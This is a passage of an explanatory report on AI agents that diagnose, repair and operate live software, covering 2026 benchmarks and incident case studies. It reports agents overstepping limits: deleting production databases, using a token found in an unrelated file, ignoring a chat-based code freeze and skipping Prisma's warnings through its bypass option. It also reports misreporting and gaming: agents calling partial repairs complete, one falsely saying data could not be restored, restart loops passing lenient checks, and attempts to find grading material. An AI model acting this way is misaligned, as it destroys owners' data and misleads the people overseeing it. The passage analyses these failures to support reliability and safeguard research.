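A model can write both the code and the proof. If it has overlooked a page that shows other people's invoices, it can't complete a valid proof, and the checker will reject whatever it submits. There is good evidence that this kind of checking works on real software. In 2011 Xuejun Yang, John Regehr and colleagues at the University of Utah tested C compilers with randomly generated programs and found faults in every one. In CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof that it translates correctly, they found faults only in parts the proof didn't cover.

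A proof also depends on its assumptions. If it assumes that the database has row-level security switched on, it doesn't apply to an app where somebody has switched it off. A proof about what a page returns doesn't cover how long the page takes to respond, so it would miss the Django flaw that let attackers discover usernames by timing the replies.

Real users test what nobody thought to specify, such as an unusual phone or a surname with an apostrophe. But rare faults take a long time to appear. The missing return value in Knight and Leveson's experiment caused about one failure in 1,650 runs. If the clinic takes 50 bookings a day, a fault that rare would appear about once a month. Users are also unlikely to report a missing access rule, because the app looks normal to them.

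| What the clinic needs | Strict compiler | Machine-checked proof | Real users |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program never misuses memory | Yes, except in code marked as unsafe | Yes | Only if it causes visible problems |
| Patients see only their own bookings | Only if the programmer builds the rule into the data types | Yes, if someone states the rule | Rarely |
| No two patients get the same slot | Rarely | Yes, if someone states the rule | Yes, after it happens |
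| Pages load quickly at busy times | No | Rarely | Yes |
| Ten years is the right time to keep records | No | No | No |

Somebody still has to choose the rules. A model that writes both the code and the rule could write a rule too weak to catch serious problems, much as some AI repairs stopped a configuration scanner's warnings without removing the danger. But a rule is far shorter than the code it governs, which makes it easier for a person to check. The clinic's manager couldn't follow a proof, but she could read "patients see only their own bookings" and notice that the receptionist needs to see those bookings too.

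## How well can agents diagnose and repair live systems?

Some faults get past reviews, compilers and proofs, and someone has to diagnose and repair them in production while customers wait. In the newest benchmark of this work, from October 2026, the best agent fully repaired the system in about 64% of attempts. Agents are often good at finding the faulty part. They fail more often during the repair, by choosing the wrong remedy, stopping too early or changing something they should have left alone.

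### What an operator does in an incident

Suppose the clinic's app stops sending reminders on a Monday morning. An operator, whether a person or an agent, goes through roughly six steps.

| Step | In the clinic's case | What an agent can look at |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | An alarm fires because the app has sent no email for an hour | Alerts, and metrics such as emails per minute |
| Form a hypothesis | The email service may be rejecting the app's key | Logs (the program's record of events), recent changes, notes on past incidents |
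| Test it | Send one email and read the reply | Replies to commands, the code, traces that follow one request through the system |
| Act | Replace the expired key | Whatever its permissions allow |
| Confirm | Check that new reminders go out, and the ones that got stuck | The same metrics, over a longer period |
| Undo | Restore the old setting if nothing improved | A record of what it changed |

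The standard remedies are fairly few, and the hard part is knowing which one fits. Google's *On-Call* lists what new engineers practise before their first shift, including moving traffic away from a group of servers, reversing a bad release and adding capacity.

An agent can go wrong by trusting a record that no longer matches the system. *InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) recreated a real incident at a university computing centre. A rebuilt server had a new cryptographic key, but a central registry still held the old one, so other machines did not trust the server. Some agents saw that the registry listed the server as "approved" and stopped investigating without comparing the keys. Outdated documents cause similar trouble. At Amazon, an engineer followed advice that an agent had drawn from an old internal wiki that was no longer accurate.

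Even inspecting a system can damage it. In another InfraBench task, agents had to recover a database using a file of recent changes that hadn't yet been merged into it. Opening the database before copying that file can destroy the evidence needed for recovery. Of the 18 combinations of agent program and model, 13 made a mistake of this kind at least once.

### How often agents find the cause

Diagnosis scores look much better than in 2025. In the OpenRCA benchmark, models had to find the cause of a failure from tens of gigabytes of logs, metrics and traces. *DataTrace* (2026) reports that even strong models solved well under half of the cases. On a different benchmark, *Beyond Fault Localization* (2026) reports a score of 90.0% for the best agent, which used a Claude Sonnet model. General-purpose agents beat every agent built specifically for finding causes, apparently because they could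 keep querying the data as evidence emerged. Most agents became less accurate as the chain of effects between cause and symptom grew longer.

An agent can reach the right diagnosis by guessing. *Cloud-OpsBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that in roughly 30% of cases, GPT-5 named the right cause without collecting the evidence to confirm it. Guessing is more dangerous if the agent can also act on its guess.

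Production systems also contain small disturbances unrelated to the failure. In *SREGym*, Clark, Su and colleagues (2026) added some to a live test system, and every agent's diagnoses got worse. The agents tended to pursue the first plausible anomaly, and some found evidence of the real cause but disregarded it because it didn't fit that anomaly. When a disk was failing, two of the agents blamed the application's code in every run, and neither suggested checking the disk.

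### How often they complete the repair

Several benchmarks from 2026 let agents change a running system and then check the result. SREGym, InfraBench and *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) set one problem at a time, while *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) releases about 60 overlapping faults in an hour.

| Benchmark | Problems | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| SREGym, May | 90 | 60.7% correctly diagnosed and repaired (Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6) |
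| InfraBench, August | 12 | 77.8% of attempts perfect (Claude Fable 5) |
| SRE-Marathon, September | About 60 per run | 2.4% of faults repaired in time (fixed rules, no language model) |
| Incident-Arena, October | 20 | 64.3% of attempts passed (GPT-6 Astra) |

SRE-Marathon is deliberately extreme, with about six faults active at any moment and each disappearing after four to twelve minutes. The agents also ran on two cheaper models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. In an easier version with five faults, one agent handled 16.7% of them from start to finish, compared with none in the full test. The result is therefore weak evidence of how agents would perform on an ordinary night on call, but it suggests that they cope badly when many things break at once.

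Scores also depend on how familiar the failures are. SREGym includes 34 problems from two earlier benchmarks, AIOpsLab and ITBench, and the best agent repaired 83.3% of those. Some of the older checks were lenient. Clark and colleagues note that an agent could pass 8 of 18 ITBench repair problems by restarting programs in a loop, which silenced the alarm without fixing the defect. On 13 new kinds of failure, the share that Claude Code diagnosed and repaired fell from 61% to 28%. The 28% figure is rough because there were so few problems, and it rose to 49% in the runs with added disturbances.

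Incident-Arena uses stricter checks and tests newer models. Agents repair an online shop, a business management program or a Slack-like chat service while simulated customers use it. After an agent says it is finished, the benchmark measures errors and delays under continued traffic, tests whether the repair lasts, and checks that the agent changed only what it was allowed to. Averaged over all effort settings, GPT-6 Astra passed 59% of attempts, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 54% and Claude Fable 5.1 passed 44%. Letting models reason for longer barely helped. Across eight models, the highest effort setting cost more than twice as much as the lowest, but the pass rate was only 43.8% compared with 39.2%, a difference that could be due to chance.

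The agents usually made their first correct change within minutes. They carried out every action in the reference solution in 1,638 attempts, but only 59% of those attempts passed. In about half of the failures, the agent stopped before the system had recovered, for example while there was still a backlog of jobs. In nearly all the others, the agent failed a safety check, often because it kept making changes after the repair was complete. One common example was raising a limit on database connections beyond the permitted maximum.

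In the clinic's case, an agent might replace the expired key, see the alarm clear and stop, leaving Monday's reminders stuck in a queue. Agents seem poor at noticing that they have fixed only part of a problem. They declared 549 of 595 attempts with a partial repair complete.

InfraBench shows a similar pattern. Agents passed 91.5% of the checks on whether the system worked again, 80.9% of those on whether the repair would last, and 38.9% of those on whether they had cleaned up afterwards. The clean-up figure comes from only two tasks.

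These scores would be easier to interpret alongside human scores. Fu and colleagues cite one such comparison, DBA-Bench, in which human database administrators safely repaired 93.4% of scenarios and the best automated system 17.9%. DBA-Bench covers only databases.

### When a repair makes things worse

Few studies measure whether an agent did more harm than good. Tian and colleagues did so by counting the failed and slow requests that users experienced and comparing the total with a run in which nobody intervened. Of the 18 combinations of agent and model, 12 reduced the harm and six increased it. Two of the six increases were at most about 3%, which may be noise. The other four combinations, all using Kimi K2.5, increased the harm by 24% to 51%. The same four agents reduced it when they used GPT-5.6 Luna.

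Doing nothing has an unusual advantage in this test because the faults go away by themselves, unlike some real faults, such as an expired key. The fixed rules had the highest repair rate but also increased the harm by 11%, so the problem isn't unique to language models.

Agents can also pick the wrong remedy after a correct diagnosis. In *Can LLMs Really Recover Microservice Failures?*, Qi, Luan and colleagues (2026) gave models the evidence from 302 staged incidents in a demonstration shop. The strongest models named the faulty service at least 91% of the time but proposed a valid remedy in only 37% to 60% of cases. Even when a model had identified both the service and the type of fault, 39.5% to 62.0% of its remedies were invalid. For example, some faults stopped a service from looking up the addresses of other services, which restarting the service wouldn't fix.

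An invalid remedy isn't necessarily harmful. A needless restart, for example, may only waste a minute. The test is also demanding, since even a fixed rule given the correct service and fault type chose a valid remedy only 60% of the time, which shows that this information isn't enough to determine the repair.

The most damaging actions seem to be rare. Gao and colleagues used a language model to look for dangerous commands among 16,511 recorded ones. Three were destructive, including the deletion of live database files, and two switched off a security protection across a whole group of machines. Most of the other flagged commands were attempts to find the benchmark's grading material. The review wasn't complete, so the true numbers could be higher. Even a low rate per command is a risk when an agent runs thousands of them, since a single deletion can cause serious damage.

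### What companies report

Google and Anthropic both use agents on call and have published accounts of how well this works. Both companies sell AI, and neither reports how often its agent is right.

*AI in SRE* (Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues) describes Google's AI Operator, which is the first responder to alerts and has run in thousands of incidents. It investigates several possible causes in parallel and proposes a remedy. For critical operations an engineer must approve the remedy, but in minor incidents AI Operator acts alone. It then waits to see whether the alert clears and investigates again if it doesn't.

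The measured benefits at Google come from tools that help people. In what Google describes as an A/B test, showing engineers an AI-written guess at the cause of an incident shortened the average time to contain it by 10%. AI-generated dashboards shortened that time by about 44% for the incidents they support. The 44% figure is harder to interpret because Google may have built the dashboards for incidents that were easier to diagnose.

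At Anthropic, Claude is the first responder when the system that builds and tests the company's code breaks down. Anthropic's *Claude on call* reports a median time of 14 minutes for Claude's first analysis, and says that Claude's quickest reports identify the cause in four minutes or less. Claude's repairs are mostly proposed code changes that an engineer reviews. Claude also keeps a file of lessons from past incidents. The lesson in one entry, about an engineer who had drawn a conclusion from a configuration file, is to check the metrics before forming a theory. Failures in this system mainly delay Anthropic's own engineers, so a wrong analysis does less harm than it would in a service that customers use.

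### No benchmark tests agents on AI-written systems

None of these benchmarks is designed to test agents on AI-written software. Most use public demo applications or established products, several of which predate coding agents. Fu and colleagues built their own Slack-like service but don't compare AI-written with human-written software. This is the central gap in the evidence, because the case against having AI run systems that AI built depends on agents misunderstanding those systems more often than others.

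It's unclear whether AI-built apps would be easier or harder for agents to repair. They may be easier if they are small and use the same few popular services. But Google's agent relies on written procedures, maps of which services depend on each other, and records of how experienced engineers handled earlier incidents, and the clinic has none of these. Papapanagiotou and colleagues also expect rapid AI-written changes to make it riskier to roll back to the last working version. If agents have merged dozens of changes since then, rolling back also removes any security fixes among them.

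Anthropic's build system may be the closest real example of agents operating AI-generated infrastructure, since Claude writes most of the company's code. But without an accuracy figure, we can't tell how well agents diagnose and repair such a system. Researchers could build the same application twice, once mostly by hand and once with agents, introduce the same faults into both, and compare how well agents repair each version.

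### Should an agent answer the alarm first?

In *On-Call Is Now Theatre*, software engineer Boris Tane (2026) argues that agents should be the first to respond to every alert. Tane says companies designed alarms and shift rotas around scarce human attention, and set few alarms because each one may wake somebody. An agent can investigate at almost no extra cost, so a company could run thousands of checks, including for changes too small to wake an engineer for. The agent would close false alarms with an explanation, fix what it could, and call a person only for something new, with the evidence already assembled.

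Tane, who is building a company around this idea, sees it as necessary as well as convenient. He says agents already write most code, so a team can only move as fast as people can work out what broke. He wants most investigations to end in a proposed change that an engineer accepts or rejects, although his plan also allows some automatic repairs. He advises teams to start with one noisy alarm and an agent that can only read data, then compare the agent's conclusions with their own for two weeks.

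Lorin Hochstein, who writes about software reliability, accepts that agents will resolve many incidents. In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, his reply to Tane on Surfing Complexity, he worries about an incident that agents can't resolve and make worse by attempting repairs instead of calling a person. People who join later would face the original fault, the effects of several failed repairs, and perhaps agents that are still making changes.

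Hochstein bases part of his argument on a law from W. Ross Ashby, a British pioneer of cybernetics, the study of control. Ashby's law states that a controller needs at least as much variety in its responses as there is in the disturbances it must counter. In a simple form:

```
number of possible outcomes  ≥  number of disturbances / number of responses
```

This assumes that the same response leads to a different outcome for each disturbance. Suppose 20 kinds of fault can stop the clinic's reminders and the operator has only four remedies. The faults then lead to at least five different outcomes, only one of which can be a fully working system. Real remedies often do better, because a restart can fix many kinds of fault, but unusual faults still need less common remedies.

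Hochstein uses Ashby's law to explain both the appeal of agents and their danger. The complexity that lets an agent respond to a huge range of situations also makes it hard for people to predict. He points to the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and expects more capable models to become harder to predict. Ashby's law explains why a flexible controller is useful, but it doesn't show that such a controller must be hard to predict.

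The two men disagree mainly about whether an agent will recognise a problem it can't solve. The benchmark results support Hochstein on this point, since agents declared most of their partial repairs complete and tended to stick with the first anomaly they found. But his scenario, as he says, requires agents that can change the live system without approval. An agent that only investigates and proposes changes can't start that chain of failed repairs, though it can mislead the person who approves its changes. That person may also be out of practice, as Bainbridge warned about operators of automated plants.

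### Two failures without language models

Automation caused expensive failures long before companies put agents on call. In late July 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital installed new software in stages on its eight order-routing servers but missed one. The new software reused a setting that had once activated an old trading function, and the missed server still had that function. When the market opened on 1 August, that server began sending a stream of unwanted orders.

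Knight's staff then suspected the new software and removed it from the seven servers where it was working correctly. This made the problem worse by activating the old function on those servers too. In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades and lost over $460 million.

This is very close to what Hochstein fears, except that people made the failed repair. Reversing the latest change is usually sensible, and an agent might well have done the same. The case also supports Tane. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 automatic emails that mentioned the old function by name, but nobody acted on them. Even an agent without permission to change anything could have read every message and raised the alarm in time.

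The Amazon Web Services outage of October 2025 began with a fault in automation. DynamoDB, a database service that many other services depend on, uses several copies of a program to update the list of network addresses where customers can reach it. One copy fell far behind. It had checked that its update was newer than the one in use, but before it applied the update, another copy installed a much newer one. The slow copy overwrote the newer list with its old update, which the other copy then deleted in a routine clean-up. That left DynamoDB with no addresses in one of Amazon's most important regions. The automation couldn't recover, so engineers had to restore the addresses by hand.

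DynamoDB was back in about three hours, but customers couldn't start new virtual servers normally until roughly 14 hours after the outage began. The system that manages Amazon's physical servers had such a large backlog that tasks expired before it could finish them and had to be queued again. Engineers had to limit incoming work and restart parts of the system. They also switched off an automatic safety feature that kept removing healthy equipment from service. Hochstein imagines people struggling against agents in a similar way.

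SREGym includes similar self-sustaining overloads, and no agent identified both interacting causes in any of them. Amazon's engineers had no established recovery procedure for the server-management system, so an agent that relied on past incidents would have had no example to follow.

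## What has happened when agents could change live systems?

Agents have deleted the live databases of several small organisations, and one reportedly caused an outage at Amazon. In the best-documented cases, the agent was working on a smaller task, misjudged what a deletion would affect, and had access to production. The owners usually got their data back, sometimes only because the hosting company had kept a copy that the owners couldn't see. AI clearly both built and operated the system in only one of these cases.

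Most of the details come from people who lost data or from companies defending their products. Useful points of comparison are who wrote the system, what the agent was supposed to do, what it got wrong, which permission let it act, what made recovery difficult, and who disputes the account.

### PocketOS

PocketOS sells software that car rental companies use for bookings, payments and vehicle tracking. On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted its production database. The agent was Cursor, a widely used coding tool, running Claude Opus 4.6. According to Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, a post that the company's founder published the next day, this is what happened:

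1. The agent was doing a routine task in staging when it ran into a mismatch between login credentials.
2. It decided to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, which is a storage area, at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway.
3. It looked for a token that would let it do this and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains.
4. It sent Railway a single deletion request, and Railway's system carried it out without asking for confirmation.
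5. The volume held the production database. Railway's backups of that volume also seemed to be gone.

The deletion took nine seconds. The central part of the request was this:

```
volumeDelete(volumeId: "3d2c42fb-...")
```

This line doesn't show whether the volume belongs to staging or production. When Crane asked the agent to explain, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and hadn't checked whether the two environments shared the volume. This explanation fits the events. The agent also quoted a rule against destructive Git commands. That rule didn't literally cover databases, but a careful engineer would have seen that it applied.

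On Saturday morning, the rental companies had no record of the people arriving to collect their cars. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the companies rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the rest of the data.

Railway recovered all of PocketOS's data, Abdelwahab writes for the company in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Railway keeps copies at another site in case a data centre fails. The ordinary backups had seemed lost because the agent's request made them look unavailable on Railway's dashboard.

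Many retellings rely on Crane's post, which he wrote before the recovery. In the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), a summary labeled as AI-generated lists "significant data loss" and doesn't mention the recovery. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* describes a company that had to rebuild what it could by hand.

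Crane and Railway disagree about whether customers can limit a token's access. Crane writes that every Railway token gives full access and can't be limited to a single environment. Abdelwahab writes that customers can limit tokens this way and that PocketOS's token had the broadest access of the types available, but he concedes that Railway didn't make the choice obvious. A narrower token might not have prevented the deletion. The narrower tokens Abdelwahab describes limit which projects and environments a program can reach, and he mentions none that allows only changes to domains, so a token for PocketOS's production environment would presumably still have allowed the agent to delete the volume.

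Railway's dashboard gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion, but deletion requests sent directly by a program took effect at once. Railway has since extended the delay to those requests.

Crane doesn't say how much of PocketOS's software AI wrote. Some customers had subscribed for five years, so parts of the software must be older than today's coding agents. The case is therefore evidence about how agents act, but not about AI-written systems. PocketOS hadn't asked the agent to operate its production systems, and surveys can miss this kind of unintended access.

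### DataTalks.Club

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which offers free courses on data engineering and machine learning. On the evening of 26 February 2026, Claude Code destroyed the live system behind the club's course platform, including two and a half years of students' homework and projects. Grigorev published an account as alexeyondata, *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, and gave more details in Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*.

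Grigorev wanted to host a second website on AWS. To save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, he told Claude to add it to the Terraform project that already managed the course platform. Claude advised him to keep the two separate, but he overruled it.

Terraform keeps a state file listing the resources it manages, and the command `terraform destroy` deletes everything on that list. The list changed twice that evening, which made the command far more dangerous.

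| Stage | What the state file listed | What `terraform destroy` would delete |
|---|---|---|
| Grigorev starts on a new laptop, with the state file still on his old computer | Nothing | Nothing |
| Claude creates some duplicate resources | The duplicates | The duplicates |
| Claude unpacks an archive from the old computer | The live course platform | The live course platform |

Because the list was empty, Terraform planned to create about a hundred resources, although Grigorev expected five or six. He had switched off Claude Code's permission checks, so the agent was already creating them while he wondered why there were so many. He stopped it and told it to delete only the duplicates and leave production alone.

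Meanwhile, Grigorev copied the archive containing the real state file to the new laptop and told Claude to use it for comparison. Claude unpacked the archive and replaced the current state file with the archived one. When it had trouble removing some of the duplicates, it proposed `terraform destroy` as a cleaner method. Grigorev hadn't noticed that the state file had changed and let the command run.

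Fortune (2026) traces the loss to a small setup mistake on a new laptop. That mistake explains the duplicates. Bringing the old state file over from the other computer was the right way to correct the mistake, but without that file, `terraform destroy` wouldn't have touched the course platform.

AWS had deleted the automatic backups along with the database. Grigorev upgraded to a support plan that added about 10% to his bill, and AWS's staff found a copy that he couldn't see in his account. They used it to restore the database 24 hours after the deletion, including one table with 1,943,200 rows.

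Nobody disputes this account, and Grigorev calls the incident his own fault. He also told Rootly that, working by hand, he wouldn't have unpacked the production state file into that folder and then run `terraform destroy`, because he knows exactly what the command does. Splitting the work between a person and an agent seems to have contributed, because Claude changed the file without connecting that to the command, and Grigorev, who understood the command, hadn't seen the change.

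The course platform's data predates Claude Code's release, and Grigorev knows its Terraform setup well enough to teach the subject, so the agent was very likely operating a system that a person built. The incident also shows that understanding a system well doesn't prevent this kind of mistake if the person isn't following what the agent does.

### Replit and SaaStr

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin spent nine days vibe coding an app for SaaStr, the community he founded for people who run software businesses. He used the agent of Replit, a service that builds and hosts apps. The agent then deleted the app's database, which held records of 1,206 executives and almost 1,200 companies. According to SaaStr, when some database queries came back empty, the agent responded by running destructive commands on the live data.

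Lemkin had told the agent to make no changes. Fortune (2025) calls this a "code and action freeze", a protective measure that should prevent changes to production. The freeze consisted of instructions in the chat, including 11 warnings in capital letters, and SaaStr notes that Replit offered no way to enforce it.

heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reports that Replit used the same database for previews, testing and production, so any command the agent ran during development could affect live data. Lemkin hadn't known this. Unlike the agent at PocketOS, Replit's agent didn't have to look for a token.

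After the deletion, Lemkin asked the agent how to recover the data, and it confidently told him that it couldn't be restored. This was false, and he later recovered it. The Stack points out that Replit's introductory guide already described a rollback feature that also reverses database changes. The agent had no information about this feature when it answered, since, according to SaaStr, it had no access to Replit's documentation.

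Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and promised a refund and an investigation, according to NDTV. Sources differ on how much was at stake. SaaStr describes a production database full of business records, while heise online reports that Lemkin later described the app as a demo that contained real data.

This is the clearest case of an AI-built, AI-run system, because the same agent wrote the app and changed it while it was live. But it is weak evidence that faults in AI-written code mislead the agents that later operate it. The deletion was possible mainly because of the shared database, which was part of Replit's platform and not the agent's code. Lemkin's dependence on the agent is better evidence of a risk of such systems. He had no other source of knowledge about his own app, and he nearly gave up on data that he could restore.

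### Why the backups seemed to be gone

In all three cases, the owner had good reason to think the backups were lost. Replit's agent told Lemkin they were, Railway's dashboard no longer showed Crane any, and AWS's control panel listed none for Grigorev. Lemkin could have found the rollback feature in Replit's guide, but Crane and Grigorev needed staff at their hosting companies to find the copies.

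The clinic's manager would probably also ask the agent, look at the dashboard and conclude that the appointments were gone. She should contact the host before doing anything else, including letting the agent attempt a repair. But three recoveries are too few to suggest that hosts can usually undo a deletion. Crane and Grigorev didn't know that their hosts kept hidden copies, so they couldn't have planned on them.

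### Amazon's December outage

The Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* (February 2026) reports that one of Amazon's own AI tools caused an outage in December 2025. Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes to a live system, and that Kiro had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment". The 13-hour interruption affected Cost Explorer, which shows AWS customers what they spend.

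Amazon blames the outage on user error, specifically a misconfigured role (a set of permissions that a person or program can take on). Its spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected, and called this "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue". Amazon also says that the outage affected one service in one of its 39 regions and that no customer asked about it.

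The two accounts partly agree. Amazon acknowledged that AI tools were involved when it told the Financial Times that their involvement was a coincidence. Its published statement doesn't address the report that Kiro chose to delete the environment. The Financial Times also reports a problem with permissions. Employees said that the company's AI tools got the same permissions as the engineers using them, and that these engineers hadn't needed a second person's approval, which is normally required.

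A second outage is also in dispute. A senior employee told the Financial Times that AI tools had caused at least two small but "entirely foreseeable" outages, and three employees said the earlier one involved another Amazon tool, Q Developer. In its statement, Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". But it had told the Financial Times that both incidents were user error and that the second hadn't affected any AWS service that customers use. So Amazon seems to deny only that the second incident affected AWS, not that it happened.

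Neither Amazon nor the Financial Times says who wrote Cost Explorer or its configuration, so the case is evidence only about agents as operators.

### Could any tool have done the same?

Amazon argues that any developer tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the December outage. Anyone with a role that allows deletion can indeed delete things, but how likely a harmful deletion is depends on who or what holds that permission.

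An ordinary deployment script deletes an environment only if somebody wrote that step into it, and a reviewer can find the step before the script runs. If the Financial Times' sources are right, Kiro decided to delete the environment while working on a problem. An engineer with the same role might also have deleted it, but would probably have known that customers were using the service.

Railway makes a similar argument about PocketOS. Abdelwahab writes that Railway's system treated the agent's request as it would have treated one from an automated deployment. But the agent had searched unrelated files for a token, which an automated deployment wouldn't have done. The agents tested by Yang, Bu and colleagues behaved in much the same way, turning to more powerful tools after an ordinary one failed.

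Other cases support Amazon's position. Anyone who ran `terraform destroy` with that state file would have deleted the course platform, and Grigorev let the agent run it. No AI was involved when Knight Capital's staff made their company's failure much worse.

Amazon told the Financial Times that it hadn't seen evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. To test this, it would have to compare how often production changes by agents and by engineers caused outages when both had similar tasks and permissions. Amazon is one of the few companies with enough changes of both kinds to make the comparison, but it gave no such figures in its statements on the outage.

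### Amazon's retail outages in March 2026

Amazon's shopping website and app failed for nearly six hours in early March 2026, and customers couldn't complete purchases or see prices. Amazon blamed a faulty software deployment. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the retail website had four high-severity incidents in one week.

The Financial Times and Amazon disagree about an internal briefing note for a meeting on the outages. This table compares the newspaper's article, *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, with Amazon's reply.

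| Question | Financial Times | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Was AI involved? | The note listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors in a trend over recent months | Only one of the outages reviewed, all from about a week, involved an AI tool |
| What did AI do? | The note didn't identify particular incidents | The tool gave an engineer wrong advice based on an outdated internal wiki, and none of the outages involved AI-written code |
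| Did Amazon add an approval rule? | Junior and mid-level engineers need a more senior engineer to approve AI-assisted changes | No |

Both accounts of AI's involvement could be true, because the note covered several months and Amazon's reply covers about a week. An "AI-assisted change" could also include one an engineer made by hand on an AI tool's advice, so the absence of AI-written code doesn't contradict the note. According to Roytburg, the Financial Times saw two versions of the document, and the later one no longer mentioned AI. Amazon may have removed the reference because it was wrong or embarrassing, and the published accounts don't show which.

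The Financial Times and Amazon directly contradict each other on the approval rule. The Financial Times attributes the rule to a note by Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president. Roytburg cites a CNBC report that Treadwell planned to add "controlled friction" to the most critical deployments. Amazon might have considered a rule and dropped it, or might not regard the requirement as new. Amazon also says the Financial Times corrected some of its initial claims.

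Amazon says even the one outage that involved an AI tool had a cause unrelated to AI, because its systems let an engineer's error spread further than it should have. The argument that AI made no difference is more convincing here than for the December outage, because a colleague could have given the same outdated advice and the engineer made the decision. But an engineer who opened the wiki page might have noticed how old it was, and an AI summary can leave that out.

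No agent changed a live system by itself in either account of the March outages. The accounts show how AI advice can contribute to an outage, but they provide little evidence about agents as operators.

### Cases from the second half of 2026

Newer models have made similar mistakes. *База данных уничтожена. Виноват я* (Antipov, 2026) describes how, in July 2026, Claude Opus 5 wiped the live database of a personal web project within ten minutes. The developer had connected the agent directly to the database and allowed it to run commands and fix problems with the database's layout.

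The command that wiped the data doesn't look like a deletion. Prisma, a tool for managing databases, can compare two versions of a database's layout. To do so, it uses a temporary "shadow" database, which it empties and then rebuilds from the project's saved change files. The agent gave it the address of the live database instead:

```
prisma migrate diff ... --shadow-database-url <address of the live database>
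```

Prisma emptied all 22 tables, and two disappeared altogether because the outdated change files didn't include them. The agent noticed the damage within minutes, stopped and told the developer, which was much better than the false statement about rollback at Replit. Backups restored only part of the data. This account relies on the developer's Reddit post.

Prisma, the company behind the tool, describes another case in which an agent asked to change a single field deleted 87 tables because the project's settings pointed to production. It also explains why warnings may not stop an agent. When a warning blocked a command, Prisma's error message included the option for skipping it, and agents tended to use that option. This explanation is more credible than most vendors' claims because a company has little reason to invent a weakness in its own product.

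In October, *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, 2026) reported that an agent had deleted the final cut of a Swedish reality show's next season. The agent had access to the production server, and the deletion erased months of work, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*. The server apparently stored finished episodes and didn't run a service for users, so the case mainly shows that agents with broad access can also destroy valuable data outside live services.

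In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face. This case is different because nobody had given the agents access to Hugging Face's systems.

### Why lists of incidents give no rate

Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, one of the largest counts so far, examined more than 7,200 public reports of AI incidents between September 2023 and May 2026 and verified 344 in which agents had harmed organisations. In 188 of these, no outside attacker was involved. Cyera is a security company that sells software for controlling AI agents, so it benefits if the problem looks large.

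It is also unclear what criterion defines the 188 cases. In a post for developers, Cyera describes them as the cases that "hit production", which is a different criterion, since an agent can cause damage outside production without any attacker. NHI Mgmt Group gives a partial breakdown of 137 cases of damage, such as deletions and financial losses, and 59 cases of weak access control or bypassed safeguards. These add up to 196, so either some cases are in both groups or the groups also include cases from outside the 188.

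Even with a perfect count of incidents, we would need to know how many agents could have caused such damage to work out how often it happens. The 188 incidents would amount to about one for every 530 systems if 100,000 agent-operated systems had been running over those years, but one for every 53,000 if there had been 10 million. Nobody has published a reliable figure for the number of such systems. The count could also rise just because more people use agents.

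Many incidents never become public. Cyera collected its cases from news reports, incident databases, research papers and developers' posts, which over-represent striking stories and mistakes that people were willing to admit. Large companies often keep quiet about their incidents. The Stack notes that Amazon publishes only about one full report a year on its outages.

Other reports are disputed, incomplete or not about live systems. The AI Incident Database's *How an AI Bot Named Kiro Took Down AWS Cost Explorer* (2026) reproduces a personal blog post that presents the Financial Times' disputed account as fact. The OECD's summary of the PocketOS case omits the recovery. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* covers an allegation that Claude Code deleted a developer's files. The deletion could have been a serious loss, but it didn't affect a live system.

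These lists also don't compare agents with people. Engineers deleted databases by mistake long before they had agents, but people are less eager to collect those accidents. The lists are still useful for learning how failures happen. In several of the cases in this section, for example, an agent mistook a production system for a disposable one.

### Which cases have AI on both sides?

Most of these cases tell us about agents as operators and very little about AI-written systems.

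| Case | Who built the system | Who made the harmful change |
|---|---|---|
| Replit and SaaStr | Replit's agent, on Replit's platform | The same agent |
| PocketOS | Unknown, but parts are older than current coding agents | A coding agent |
| DataTalks.Club | Probably Grigorev, for the most part | Claude Code, with Grigorev's approval |
| Amazon Cost Explorer | Unknown | Kiro, according to the Financial Times |
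| Amazon's retail site, the outage involving an AI tool | Unknown, but Amazon says that no AI-written code was involved | An engineer following an AI tool's advice |
| Personal web project | Unknown | Claude Opus 5 |

The cases support the last step in the argument about fragility, that an operating agent can act quickly on a mistaken understanding of the system. They also show that this can happen when the earlier steps don't hold. Grigorev's agent destroyed a system that its owner understood well, and nothing suggests that flawed code was to blame.

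These accounts don't show that AI-written parts make such mistakes more likely, because none of them traces an agent's mistake to something an earlier agent had produced, such as a misleading volume name or a token with too many permissions. Crane created the PocketOS token himself, and Replit designed the shared database. The outdated change files in the personal web project come closest, but Antipov doesn't say who wrote them or who let them become outdated.

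Such links may exist without anyone recording them. After an outage, a team wants to know which command did the damage and seldom has a reason to ask who wrote the file the agent misread. If an agent wrote the file, the project's history often shows it, so the team could add this to its incident report with little extra work.

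## Which safeguards work, and what do they cost?

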